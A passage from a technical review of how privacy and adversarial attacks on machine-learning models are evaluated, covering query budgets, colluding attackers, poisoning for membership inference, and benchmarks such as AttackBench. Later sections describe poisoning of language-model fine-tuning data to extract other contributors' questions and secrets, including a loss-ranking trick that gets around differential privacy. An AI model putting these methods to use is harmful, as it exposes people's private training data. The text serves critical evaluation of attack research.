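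This may be why distances helped black-box attackers less at low false positive rates. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, using distances raised the share of members found from 0.4% to 0.6% when the attacker had separate data, and from 0.4% to 7.3% when the attacker had part of the real training set.

### Counting queries and shadow models

Liu and colleagues present their combinations as improvements on existing attacks, so the preservation test should use the main attack's threat model. They specify the attacker's access to the model and auxiliary data, and the combinations generally stay within those limits. For example, the Square Attack needs scores for all classes, but the black-box membership attack already requires them. An estimate from property inference also doesn't count as data the attacker held beforehand. The LiRA version of the evaluation-stage combination may be an exception, because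 it takes the property's distribution as known instead of estimating it.

The threat model sets no limit on queries. The missing limit doesn't matter for white-box attackers, who can run PGD on their own copy of the model. But a black-box membership attack normally needs about one query per record, and searching for an adversarial example adds many more.

| Way of finding the distance or testing robustness | Extra queries per record |
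|---|---|
| Square Attack, successful searches on three ImageNet models | 31 to 197 on average |
| Square Attack, failed searches | Up to the limit, usually 10,000 |
| Random noise, labels only | Under 300 to about 700 |
| Search along the decision boundary, labels only | About 2,500 to 6,000 |

The Square Attack figures come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, and the label-only figures come from Choquette-Choo and colleagues and Peng and colleagues. The original attack would take 1,000 queries to test 1,000 records. Adding a search that averages 73 queries per record, as the Square Attack did on an ImageNet ResNet-50, would raise the total to 74,000. If every search reached a 10,000-query limit without succeeding, the total would be about 10 million.

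If the threat model allows only the original attack's single query, the black-box combination exceeds that limit, and reporting the gain without the extra queries hides the violation. If queries are unlimited, the combination preserves the threat model, but then the original attack should get more queries too, which it could use on shifted or rotated copies of each record. The benefit of additional queries can also shrink quickly. In the experiments by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, the attack that combined distances with shifted images needed about 12,500 queries per record instead of 2,500 and gained about one percentage point.

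An attacker can avoid most of these queries by using more data. In OSLO, the attacker trains surrogate models on auxiliary data and uses them to alter each record just enough that the target should misclassify it if it is not a member. The attacker then sends the altered image to the target once, and calls the record a member if the target still classifies it correctly. On CIFAR-10, 96.2% of the records identified this way were members, compared with at most 71.4% for earlier label-only attacks, some of which used about 6,000 queries. But the attacker needed 25,000 images from the same distribution as the target's training data, which some of the earlier attacks did not require.

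Adding property inference also requires more computation. Attribute inference by itself trains one small classifier, while the supporting property attack used 1,000 shadow models, each trained like the target. This support improved membership inference by 3.8 points on ResNet18 and CIFAR10. According to Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, the leading membership attacks already train hundreds of shadow models, and the method they propose needs less than 5% of that computation. A fair comparison would give the original membership attack another 1,000 shadow models.

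The timing of shadow model training can also matter. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses what one record's membership can reveal about another's. The attacker must train shadow models after learning which records to test. The paper treats attackers who must finish training beforehand as a separate case, with a separate attack. An evaluator who combines attacks from the two cases should state which case applies.

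### When the extra information hurts

Liu and colleagues also tested the combinations on ResNet18 models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the model. The parameter ε, unrelated to the perturbation budget, sets this limit, and smaller values give stronger privacy. The table shows the accuracy of property inference before and after adding adversarial distances.

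| Privacy parameter ε | CelebA | CIFAR10 | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% → 79% | 89% → 61% | 83% → 67% |
| 20 | 73% → 77% | 79% → 54% | 83% → 79% |
| 50 | 71% → 74% | 79% → 67% | 89% → 78% |

The distances made the attack worse in all six tests on CIFAR10 and Places. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise in these models' outputs. The models were also very inaccurate. At ε = 10, they classified only about 30% of CIFAR10 test images correctly, so the distance to an error was probably zero or tiny for most images and revealed little about the training data.

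A careful attacker could avoid most of this loss. They know the mix behind each of their own shadow models, so they can measure whether distances help and leave them out if they don't. This works only if the shadow models resemble the target, so the attacker has to know or guess that the target's developer used differential privacy.

Differential privacy did not stop the other combinations. In one black-box test on CIFAR10, adding distances raised membership inference accuracy from 52.9% to 65.9%. But at every ε, the CIFAR10 models trained on an even mix were 5.6 to 6.7 points less accurate on their training images than on test images. The gap attack would therefore have scored below 50%. The distances may reflect memorization that accuracy does not show, or a difference between the training and test images.

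Attribute inference supported by property inference still reached 74.3% on CIFAR10 at ε = 10, down from 89.4% without differential privacy. Differential privacy protects individual records but does not guarantee protection for attributes that the model can recognize in new images or for the overall mix of its training data, so this result does not mean the defense failed.

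## Attackers who pool access, data and stolen models

Those combinations assume a single attacker who can access the model only after training. Liu and colleagues left out model extraction because they equate a stolen copy with white-box access. They also left out attacks on training because the attacker would have to take part in building the model. Duddu and colleagues study both as collusion, in which one attacker carries out an attack and another uses the outcome to improve a different attack.

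The disagreement is about who counts as the attacker. Liu and colleagues fix one person's access and ask what several attacks can achieve with it. Duddu and colleagues list eight roles in building and running a model, from data owner to client, and let people in different roles pass results to each other. They also suggest a motive for sharing. Someone who searches for an adversarial example by querying a model usually throws away every answer except the one that worked. The discarded answers are useful to someone else training a copy of the model, so the two could trade them or share the cost of the queries.

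The preservation test applies to colluders if the evaluator lists what they need as a group. If two colluders use the same answer, it counts once toward the group's total. Two clients who may each send 5,000 queries can send 10,000 between them, so a threat model that limits queries per account should also specify how many accounts the attacker may control.

### What an extracted copy gives the attacker

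A stolen copy is usually a poor substitute for the target's parameters. Wang and Luan extracted a classifier of medical images by querying it with everyday photographs and a different kind of medical image. Copies trained on the target's class probabilities reached 37.06% accuracy, and those trained on its labels alone reached 40.15%. Both scores beat the 11% or so expected from guessing among the nine classes, but an attacker with the real parameters would have had an exact copy of the target.

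A copy can also be measured by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the target, rather than by its accuracy. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that a copy can closely match an inaccurate target, or be accurate without reproducing the target's decision boundary. Fidelity matters more to an attacker preparing adversarial examples, who needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target.

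The difference between a copy and the original is even greater for privacy attacks. *ImpMIA* (2025) infers membership from a model's trained parameters. A copy is trained on the attacker's own queries, so applying the method to a copy should mainly identify the images the attacker sent. However, the target's answers do pass some information about its training data to the copy. *Marich* (2023) used membership inference on copies to measure how much they revealed about the target, and in most cases its copies came closer to the target's results than copies made by rival methods.

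After extraction, the attacker therefore has white-box access to a model that resembles the target, but still only black-box access to the target. Liu and colleagues' reason for excluding extraction would be sound only if the copy were perfect.

### Matching one attack's results to another's needs

To predict which attackers could gain from colluding, Duddu and colleagues look for a factor that one attack changes and another depends on. Of their seven factors, three describe what poisoning can do to a model, and four describe what an attacker can learn from a finished model.

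| First attack | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | More rare records in the training data; larger differences in the model's behavior between datasets or between groups of people |
| Evasion, membership inference or data reconstruction | Better auxiliary data |
| Attribute or distribution inference | Knowledge of the mix of the training data |
| Model extraction | A local model that behaves like the target; knowledge of its architecture |

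To apply the rule, an evaluator finds a factor that the two attacks share and checks whether the first attack changes it in the direction that helps the second. If so, the attackers could gain by colluding. If the first attack changes it in the opposite direction, they probably could not. If the attacks share no factor, the rule does not apply. For example, extraction produces a local model that behaves like the target, and distribution inference works better with such a model, so the rule predicts a gain. Poisoning adds rare records, which extracted copies tend to learn badly, so poisoning should not help extraction.

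Duddu and colleagues revised the rule to count only the needs that the second attacker has not already met. An attacker with white-box access to the target gains nothing from a stolen copy, while one who knows only the architecture still gains, but less. Similarly, an attacker who already holds the whole training set has no use for reconstructed records or an estimate of the set's makeup.

The rule is hard to refute because it nearly always predicts a gain. Duddu and colleagues list 37 pairs of attacks and mark 36 as having potential for collusion. The rule should have made no prediction for one of those 36, attribute inference followed by distribution inference, because their tables show no factor that the two attacks share. They also checked the rule against 40 earlier papers, but they had already used some of those papers to link attacks to factors, so agreement with them is weak evidence.

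That leaves five new experiments. SSG's *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), a blog post from the same research group, concludes that the rule accurately predicts new cases. All five results matched the predictions, but four of the predictions were that one attack would help another, and whether the results support those four depends on what the combined attack was compared with.

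### Extraction followed by distribution inference

In the first of these, the attacker tries to tell which of two ratios the target's training data had. The ratio is of sexes in CelebA and of races in UTKFace, another set of face photographs. Duddu and colleagues ran the usual attack first with shadow models trained without using the target, then with shadow models extracted from it.

| Dataset and ratios | Independent shadow models | Extracted, different architecture | Extracted, same architecture |
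|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 0.45 or 0.55 | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| CelebA, 0.475 or 0.525 | 55.0% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| UTKFace, 0.45 or 0.55 | 55.0% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| UTKFace, 0.475 or 0.525 | 45.5% | 88.0% | 92.5% |

These gains are too large to be due to chance, even though the CelebA baselines varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 15 and 18 points. But the two versions had different resources. The baseline attack trained its shadow models without querying the target, and queried it only at the end, to classify it. The other version also used the target's answers to train its extracted models. Duddu and colleagues do not report how many extra queries this took.

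A fairer baseline would spend the same queries on distribution inference directly. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) describes one way to do this. The attacker trains local models at each ratio, sends the same inputs to them and to the target, and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much their predictions differ. The attacker chooses the ratio whose models' predictions are closer to the target's on average. More queries give a better estimate of these differences, so the baseline might improve a good deal without any extraction.

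Duddu and colleagues also do not specify how they labelled each extracted model with its ratio. As *Distribution inference risks* (2022) explains, the attacker has to know each shadow model's ratio to train the classifier that infers the target's ratio. An attacker could sample their own photographs at each ratio and have the target label them, which would need no further access. If the researchers instead extracted copies from several models whose ratios they already knew, the attacker would need those models too.

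### Reconstructed training records

In three other experiments, the first attacker reconstructs some of the target's training records and gives them to a second attacker, who replaces part of their own auxiliary data with them. The first attacker reconstructs the records from gradients computed in training, so Duddu and colleagues assume white-box access, as in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of data.

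| Second attack | No replacement | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference, one CIFAR dataset | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Membership inference, the other CIFAR dataset | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Attribute inference, CelebA | 69.3% | 71.5% | 73.1% | 74.0% |
| Attribute inference, UTKFace | 62.9% | 64.9% | 66.0% | 67.4% |
| Distribution inference, CelebA, 0.5 or 0.1 | 60.5% | 64.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |
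| Distribution inference, CelebA, 0.5 or 0.9 | 63.4% | 80.8% | 82.8% | 87.7% |
| Distribution inference, UTKFace, 0.5 or 0.1 | 62.7% | 74.1% | about 76% | about 76% |
| Distribution inference, UTKFace, 0.5 or 0.9 | 60.3% | 72.5% | 72.8% | 75.3% |

The rows use different measures. For membership inference, the figure is the share of members the attack finds at a false positive rate of 0.01. For attribute inference, it is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the attack ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For distribution inference, it is accuracy.

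The gain in membership inference was small, and it shrank at the higher replacement rate. Each test had 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so guessing at a 1% false positive rate would find about 10 members. On the first dataset, the original attack found 15. Using reconstructed records raised this to 35 at 50% replacement, but the count fell to 21 at 75%. Duddu and colleagues suggest that the benefit levels off after a few hundred records, while the errors from inexact reconstructions, each of which acts like a slightly mislabeled member, add up.

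The gains in distribution inference are much larger, but an attacker who can see the gradients has other options. *Distribution inference risks* describes attacks that infer the mix of the training data from the model's weights. According to *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, an earlier black-box attack performed much worse than white-box ones in most settings. The attacker who sees the gradients might therefore have done better by inferring the ratio directly than by reconstructing records for someone else to use. Duddu and colleagues did not test this.

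The revised rule misses this problem because it doesn't cover cases where the first attacker's access makes the second attack unnecessary. It applies only when the second attacker's own access makes help unnecessary, which isn't true here because the second attacker has only black-box access.

### Did poisoning really hinder extraction?

The fifth experiment tested the only prediction that attackers would not benefit. Duddu and colleagues put a backdoor into classifiers by poisoning their training data, then extracted copies with up to 25,000 queries. The table gives results for 25,000 queries.

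| Dataset and poison rate | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 87.4% | 85.9% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 78.2% | 78.9% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 62.2% | 56.1% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 33.7% | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 37.5% |

Poisoning made both the target models and their stolen copies less accurate, so the copies' lower accuracy does not show that the models became harder to steal. On CIFAR-100, a 5% poison rate lowered the target's accuracy by 28.6 points and the copy's by 21.3. The copies of poisoned models were slightly more accurate than the models they came from.

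Fidelity is better evidence because a copy could agree perfectly with an inaccurate target. It fell by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 26 on CIFAR-100. This fits the prediction, but a model that is wrong two-thirds of the time may give erratic answers that are hard to imitate, whatever caused its errors. Comparing the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one of the same accuracy would separate the two explanations. At the smallest budget, 2,500 queries, fidelity on CIFAR-10 barely changed until the poison rate reached 20%.

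The paper's text gives poison rates of 0.05% to 0.2%, chosen to avoid harming the model much, but its results table gives 5% to 20%. With 25,000 training images, 0.05% would be about 12 images and 5% would be 1,250. Twelve images are very unlikely to cut a classifier's accuracy from 62% to 34%, so the table is probably right and the text probably writes fractions as percentages (0.05 as 0.05%). In that case, the poisoning seriously damaged the target, and we can learn little from the experiment about subtle poisoning.

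### Poisoning that exposes other people's data

Poisoning can make privacy attacks much stronger. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed this by changing one step in a standard privacy game. In the original game, a challenger trains a model on a dataset plus one secret item, and the attacker queries the model and guesses the item. In the new game, the attacker may first add records to the training data. For membership inference, the secret item is either a particular record or nothing.

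The poison has to increase the difference that the original record makes to the model. Adding many copies of the target record fails because the model then memorizes the record whether or not the original was in the training data, so the attacker can't tell the two cases apart.

An attacker who can add records to the training data can use them to learn whether a target record was already there. Suppose a nearest-neighbor classifier labels an input by majority vote among the three closest training records. The attacker adds two copies of the target record, one with the right label and one with a wrong label, and a third record very close by with the same wrong label. If the original is in the training data, the three closest records are the original and the two copies, and the right label wins by two votes to one. If the original is absent, the nearby record gets the third vote and the wrong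 label wins. A single query on the target then reveals with certainty whether the original is in the training data, provided that no other training record is as close as the nearby one.

A similar method works on neural networks, though the test is less clean. Tramèr and colleagues added copies of a target image to the training data, all with the same wrong label, so that the correctly labeled original, if it was also there, became an outlier with a strong influence on the model. They tested 250 target images per dataset, using LiRA with 128 shadow models.

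| Measure | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 members found, at 0.1% false positives | 7% | 59% (8 copies per target) |
| CIFAR-100 members found, at 0.1% false positives | 22% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 false positives when the attack finds half the members | 24% | 0.05% |
| Median guesses to find a six-digit secret in a language model's training text | 9,018 | 230 (64 poisoned sentences) |

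The last row can also be expressed as exposure in bits, which is log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret). With a million possible secrets, poisoning raised exposure at the median rank from 6.8 bits to 12.1 bits. If the attacker's first guess were correct, exposure would be 19.9 bits.

Poisoning did the most harm to records that had been safe. Among the 5% of CIFAR-10 images hardest to attack, four poisoned copies raised the share of members found from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning made little difference to the most exposed images, where the original attack already found 73% of members.

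The attack exceeds the ordinary membership threat model by changing the training data, an extension that Tramèr and colleagues declare in the definition of their game. Poisoning can also save computation. With 16 poisoned copies and no shadow models, a simple threshold found 43% of members at the same false positive rate, compared with 7% for the unpoisoned attack with 128 shadow models. Neither attacker is stronger under the partial order, because one can write to the training data and the other can train many models.

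Poisoning can also weaken the attack. When each copy had a different wrong label, the attack did worse at low false positive rates than it did without poisoning. When the developer capped how much any one example could contribute to the loss, adding more than one copy made the attack less effective.

An attacker who wants to expose everyone's data needs to control far more of the training set. Tramèr and colleagues considered two parties who pool their data to train a model, where one attacks the other by giving all its own records the same label. When the attacker controlled half the training data, the share of the other party's records it identified as training members rose from 9% to 16%.

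### Newer poisoning attacks on language models

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies developers who fine-tune a language model for a task using examples from the public. The attacker contributes about 2% of the examples and later tries to recover questions that other people contributed, seeing only the text the finished model generates. The attacker's poisoned examples teach the model to respond to a named topic with a question about it, which makes it more likely to repeat other contributors' questions.

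Furukawa and Oprea compared this attacker with a malicious provider who had tampered with the base model before the developer received it. The table shows the share of other people's questions that each attacker recovered almost word for word, for two of the eight pairings of model and dataset.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-14B, math questions | Llama-3.1-8B, math and coding questions |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 2.38% | 1.90% |
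| Malicious provider | 2.30% | 2.21% |
| Contributor, 100 poisoned examples | 8.44% | 6.07% |
| Contributor, 50 poisoned examples | 8.84% | 5.85% |

The contributor with 100 poisoned examples beat the provider in all eight pairings, though for one model poisoning improved the contributor's result only from 1.19% to 1.28%. The provider is a weak baseline, because in four of the eight pairings it recovered less than an attacker who did no poisoning. The provider controls the base model and the contributor controls some of the later examples, so neither has all of the other's access.

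Furukawa and Oprea then had the target answer the recovered questions and trained a copy on the results, so poisoning supported data extraction, which in turn supported model extraction. On the math questions, the copy's answers scored 31.0 for overlap with reference answers, compared with 30.3 without poisoning, 24.0 for the base model and 32.5 for the target. Nearly all the improvement over the base model was therefore possible without poisoning.

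Even that small gain relied on information the attacker would not have. Furukawa and Oprea trained the copy on the recovered questions that most resembled the real ones, and selecting those requires access to the real questions. They describe these conditions as favorable, so the gain is best treated as an upper bound.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a specific secret, such as an identity number in a form whose layout the attacker knows. The attacker makes the model assign a high loss to wrong numbers in the same field. When the model then trains on the real form, it has to memorize the true number as an exception. The paper reports separate results for three attackers, each of whom later queries the finished model.

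| What the attacker controls in training | Highest extraction rate, language models | Highest extraction rate, vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| The loss function and some training data | 100% | 90% |
| Some training data only | 86% | 83% |
| One participant in federated learning | 100% | 86% |

Separate results let readers judge each figure against the right threat model. In the middle row, the threat model gives the attacker a surrogate, and the method uses one with the same architecture as the target. An attacker who had to guess the architecture might do worse than the result in this row.

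The first row lacks a suitable comparison. Tramèr and colleagues note that someone who controls part of the training code can already use the finished model to smuggle out training data. An attacker who can rewrite the loss function may be able to do this too, so a rate of 100% does not show that poisoning helped.

Differential privacy stopped the models from generating the secret directly. Al Mamun and colleagues got around it by asking for the loss on candidate numbers instead. They ranked each candidate s by

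(average loss on numbers close to s − loss on s) / loss on s.

If a candidate has a loss of 2 and its neighbors average 5, it scores 1.5. If the neighbors average 2.2, it scores only 0.1. The true secret should score high because the poisoning raised its neighbors' loss. This attack needs loss values, which a service that returns only text does not provide, so its success does not show that the attacker who failed could succeed.

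### The pooled-access baseline

A comparison with the second attacker alone mixes the benefit of combining two methods with the benefit of extra access. To separate them, an evaluator should compare the combined attack with the best single attack available to someone who holds everything the colluders hold. Let S(a) be the success rate of attack a, and let P be the colluders' pooled access, data, permitted changes and budget. Then

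gain from combining = S(combined attack) − the highest S(a) among single attacks that need no more than P.

Suppose a black-box attacker finds 2% of members alone and 4% with records reconstructed by a white-box partner. Colluding gained the black-box attacker two percentage points. But if a white-box membership attack would have found 6%, the pair chose the wrong method and found two points fewer than it could have.

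| Combined attack | Baseline used | Baseline with pooled access |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, then distribution inference | Shadow models that never queried the target | The best distribution attack with the same total queries |
| Reconstruction, then membership inference | LiRA without the reconstructed records | The best membership attack with gradients and the same auxiliary data |
| Reconstruction, then distribution inference | A black-box attack without the reconstructed records | An attack that reads the model's weights |
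| Poisoning, then membership inference (Tramèr and colleagues) | The same inference attack without poisoning | Much the same, since the right to add records reveals nothing by itself |

*LeakBoost* (2026) is a natural candidate for the second row. It assumes full access to the target's parameters and auxiliary data from the same distribution, both of which the colluders have. *ImpMIA* fits less well because, although it needs no auxiliary data, it needs a pool of candidates that contains the whole training set, which the colluders may not have.

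More access does not guarantee a better attack, so the baseline has to be the best attack available, even if another uses more access. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, white-box membership attacks did not clearly beat black-box ones. Colluders with white-box access can still use black-box attacks, so extra access can raise the baseline but never lower it.

Whether a method counts as one attack or two can also be arbitrary. Du and colleagues train a few models to imitate the target and then use them to infer membership, and they report that this substantially outperforms earlier attacks. Their method could be called a single attack or extraction followed by membership inference. An evaluator can avoid this question by allowing any established method in the baseline, however it is classified, as long as it uses only the resources in the pool.

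Comparing the combined attack with the second attacker's own baseline still measures how much that attacker would gain from a partner, and so how much they might pay for one. Duddu and colleagues' account of attack markets depends on this information, but the comparison does not show that the combination is a better method.

Colluders who cannot share their access can still run attacks for each other. For example, a participant in federated learning can hand over reconstructed records but perhaps not live access to the gradients, which a buyer would need to run a white-box attack. The participant could run the attack for the buyer and sell the answer. An evaluator who leaves that option out of the baseline should say what would prevent it, such as a buyer who won't reveal which record they are asking about, or a participant whose access ended before the buyer approached them.

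## Comparing attacks on classifiers on equal terms

The pooled-access baseline gives a single attack the same resources as a combination. When ranking any two attacks, an evaluator can likewise attribute a difference in results to the attacks themselves only if both had the same target models, test inputs, permitted change to those inputs, access, auxiliary data, computation and tuning.

Published comparisons often aren't on equal terms. *Evaluating the Evaluators* points to mismatched models and measures, library versions of attacks that nobody had checked against the original code, and unequal computing budgets. One paper may report the success rate at a fixed ε and another the median change an attack needed, and readers can't convert one into the other. Test images can differ too. ImageNet is so large that researchers often test on their own subsets, which others may be unable to reconstruct.

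As with transfer attacks, two attacks that run for the same number of steps may use different amounts of computation. If each step takes one forward and one backward pass, 100 steps take 200 passes, and five random restarts raise the total to 1,000. Tuning only the new attack favors it, so an evaluator can run every attack at its default settings, or give every attack the same number of tuning trials, as Panfilov and colleagues did for 25 earlier attacks.

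### Why one budget can reverse a ranking

Suppose two attacks each look for the smallest ℓ∞ change that fools a classifier on five images. The table gives the changes they find, in units of 1/255.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| Attack B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Counting the images that each attack fools within a given budget produces its success curve.

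| Budget ε | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Attack B | 0% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

Attack B leads by 20 points at the usual budget of 8/255, but attack A leads by 20 points at 4/255. The curves cross between 5/255 and 6/255, so testing only one budget could make either attack look stronger.

Error curves measured on real models also cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, used the same measurement to compare classifiers instead of attacks. At a budget of 1/255, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had an error rate of 38% under attack, against 43% for a model trained with a different defense. At 8/255 the adversarially trained model did worse, with 92% against 73%. They also proved that for any two sets of budgets with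 none in common, there can be two classifiers that rank one way on the first set and the opposite way on the second, so testing a few more budgets does not settle the order at the rest. Of the 22 robustness papers they reviewed from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single budget.

A single budget is still the right choice for testing a claim about that budget. If a defense's designers claim robustness at 8/255, attack B is the better test of that claim, regardless of the results at 4/255.

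### How AttackBench ranks attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ranks attacks over the whole range of budgets. The benchmark, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, covers gradient-based attacks on image classifiers and sorts them into two families. Fixed-budget attacks, such as PGD, search for the largest error within a given ε, while minimum-norm attacks, such as FAB, search for the smallest change that causes an error.

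AttackBench tests every attack on the same models, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, which have a range of defenses. It uses the full CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images. It stores a digital fingerprint of each image so that later evaluators can check that they are using the same images.

AttackBench allows each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It enforces this limit without editing the attack's code by putting a wrapper around the target model that counts every pass. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but gets no more useful information. The wrapper also records the smallest successful change found during the run, because some attacks return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better.

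Fixed-budget attacks don't search for the smallest change, so AttackBench runs them at up to ten values of ε, starting at 1/255 for ℓ∞ attacks. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one of each, then searches between them. For example, if an attack fails at 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, the next run uses 6/255. All ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 200.

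The results give each attack a curve of robust accuracy against ε. AttackBench then builds a best-known curve by taking, for each image, the smallest change that any attack found. An attack's optimality on one model is

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the best-known curve),

where ρ is the model's accuracy on clean images and ε₀ is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best-known result on every image, and a score of 0 means that it found nothing within ε₀. The final score is the average over all the models, with a separate ranking for each norm.

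In the five-image example, the best-known changes are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 12, so ε₀ is 12. If the model classifies all five clean images correctly, the area under each curve is the average change, counting anything above 12 as 12. The areas are 5.6 for the best-known curve, 6.8 for A and 6.6 for B. Attack A therefore scores (12 − 6.8)/(12 − 5.6), or 0.81, and B scores 0.84.

### Leading attacks and differences between libraries

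Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the original developers' code. They report 815 experiments, but their breakdown of 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet adds up to 650. The table shows the attacks with the highest optimality.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
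| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

APGD, which also supplies two of AutoAttack's components, did well even though, as a fixed-budget attack, it had to divide its passes among several values of ε. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks could still improve on the best single one. Members of the AttackBench team had helped develop σ-zero and DDN, but the released code and stored results make it easier for outsiders to check how those attacks ranked.

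Some attacks used far fewer passes than the limit allowed. Targeted APGD used about 1,200 passes per image in the ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10, while PGD used 1,990 and scored 93.2%. The same number of passes can also take different amounts of time. For ℓ1 attacks on ImageNet, APGD scored 0.7 points higher than PDPGD but took three times as long.

Some of the largest differences were between versions of the same attack. On the ℓ1 test for CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its developers' version and 26% in a library called ART. The ART version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so under the tight limit on passes it ran out before it could try smaller budgets. An evaluator could probably recover most of the difference by changing that setting. On ImageNet, the developers' version scored only 36.2% for ℓ2 and 39.1% for ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97.0% for the version in another library,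 AdvLib. A likely reason is that the AdvLib version uses the DLR loss by default, while the developers' version uses cross-entropy.

A new attack can therefore appear to beat APGD by 50 points because its developers compared it with a weaker implementation of APGD. AttackBench exposes this problem but does not remove the effect of tuning. It runs nearly every attack at its default settings, which favors attacks whose defaults happen to suit 2,000 passes.

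### Limits of a best-known result

The best-known curve depends on the attacks used to build it. If all of those attacks miss a small change that fools the model, an attack can score 1 and still be far from the true optimum. This is most likely when a defense masks its gradients, because every attack in AttackBench relies on gradients.

Adding an attack can also change the other attacks' scores, and even their order. Suppose we add a third attack to the five-image example. It does worse than A and B on the first four images but fools the model on image 5 with a change of 8. The smallest known changes are now 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, so ε₀ falls from 12 to 8. Attack A's score rises to 0.88 and B's falls to 0.69. A has overtaken B, although neither attack has changed, because A's failures on images 4 and 5 now lower its score less.

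A pool of 100 implementations should make such swings rarer, but the hardest image still sets the range of budgets that the overall score covers. For one defended CIFAR-10 model, the published ℓ∞ curves run to about 0.35, 11 times the usual budget of 8/255. Few evaluators would permit changes as large as those in most of that range. Anyone interested in a particular budget should look at the curve at that budget as well as the overall score.

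Scionis and colleagues also object that AttackBench tests attacks one at a time, so it doesn't show which ones would work well together, and that it gives them all the same limit even though some rarely improve after their first 100 or 200 passes. The best-known curve itself has no such limit. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, it combines 33 implementations, which could use 66,000 passes per image in total. The curve is a useful reference, but it doesn't represent a competing attack run with the same amount of computation.

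### Transfer attacks in a common benchmark

AttackBench covers only white-box attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 transfer attacks and tests many of them under shared settings. Unless an attack requires otherwise, the altered images are made on a ResNet-50 surrogate, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and ten steps for untargeted attacks. The images are then tested on 13 models: four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defenses.

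The table shows the untargeted attack with the highest average success rate in each of their six categories. The last column, calculated from the same results, leaves out the convolutional networks.

| Category | What the attack changes | Leader | All 13 models | Transformers and defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | How it computes and uses gradients | MEF | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| Input transformation | The image, before each gradient | OPS | 91.2% | 87.7% |
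| Objective function | The loss it tries to raise | BFA | 71.6% | 61.7% |
| Generation-based | Trains a network to produce the changes | LTP | 75.1% | 64.4% |
| Model-related | The surrogate itself | DRA | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| Ensemble-based | The number of surrogates | MBA | 74.1% | 63.0% |

The last column matters because the 13 models include the surrogates, to which the attacker has white-box access. Most categories have one surrogate, but the ensemble tests used all four convolutional networks as surrogates. The basic ensemble attack averaged 66.8% on all 13 models and 52.2% on the nine that were not surrogates. The six leaders rank in the same order on both averages, but attacks with closer scores might not.

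Newer attacks often failed to beat older ones. VMI-FGSM, which steadies each step by averaging gradients from nearby points, averaged 52.7%, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM reached 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to unfair comparisons in the original papers. Some of those papers compared input transformations only with gradient-based attacks, which are generally weaker.

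They identify several other mismatches that can distort a comparison:

- **Model weights.** A widely used library has released updated ResNet weights that are harder to attack, so results on the old and new versions are not comparable.
- **Saved images.** Some papers test altered images with unrounded pixel values, but an attacker usually has to submit an ordinary image file. Saving as JPG alters pixels again, so an evaluator should measure the change after saving.
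- **Choice of targets.** DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image, averaged 49.6%, while TIM, which shifts it, averaged 38.8%. Against a defense called DiffPure, TIM was ahead by 32.3% to 19.9%.
- **Computation.** Many recent attacks compute several gradients at each step, so giving every attack ten steps favors them.

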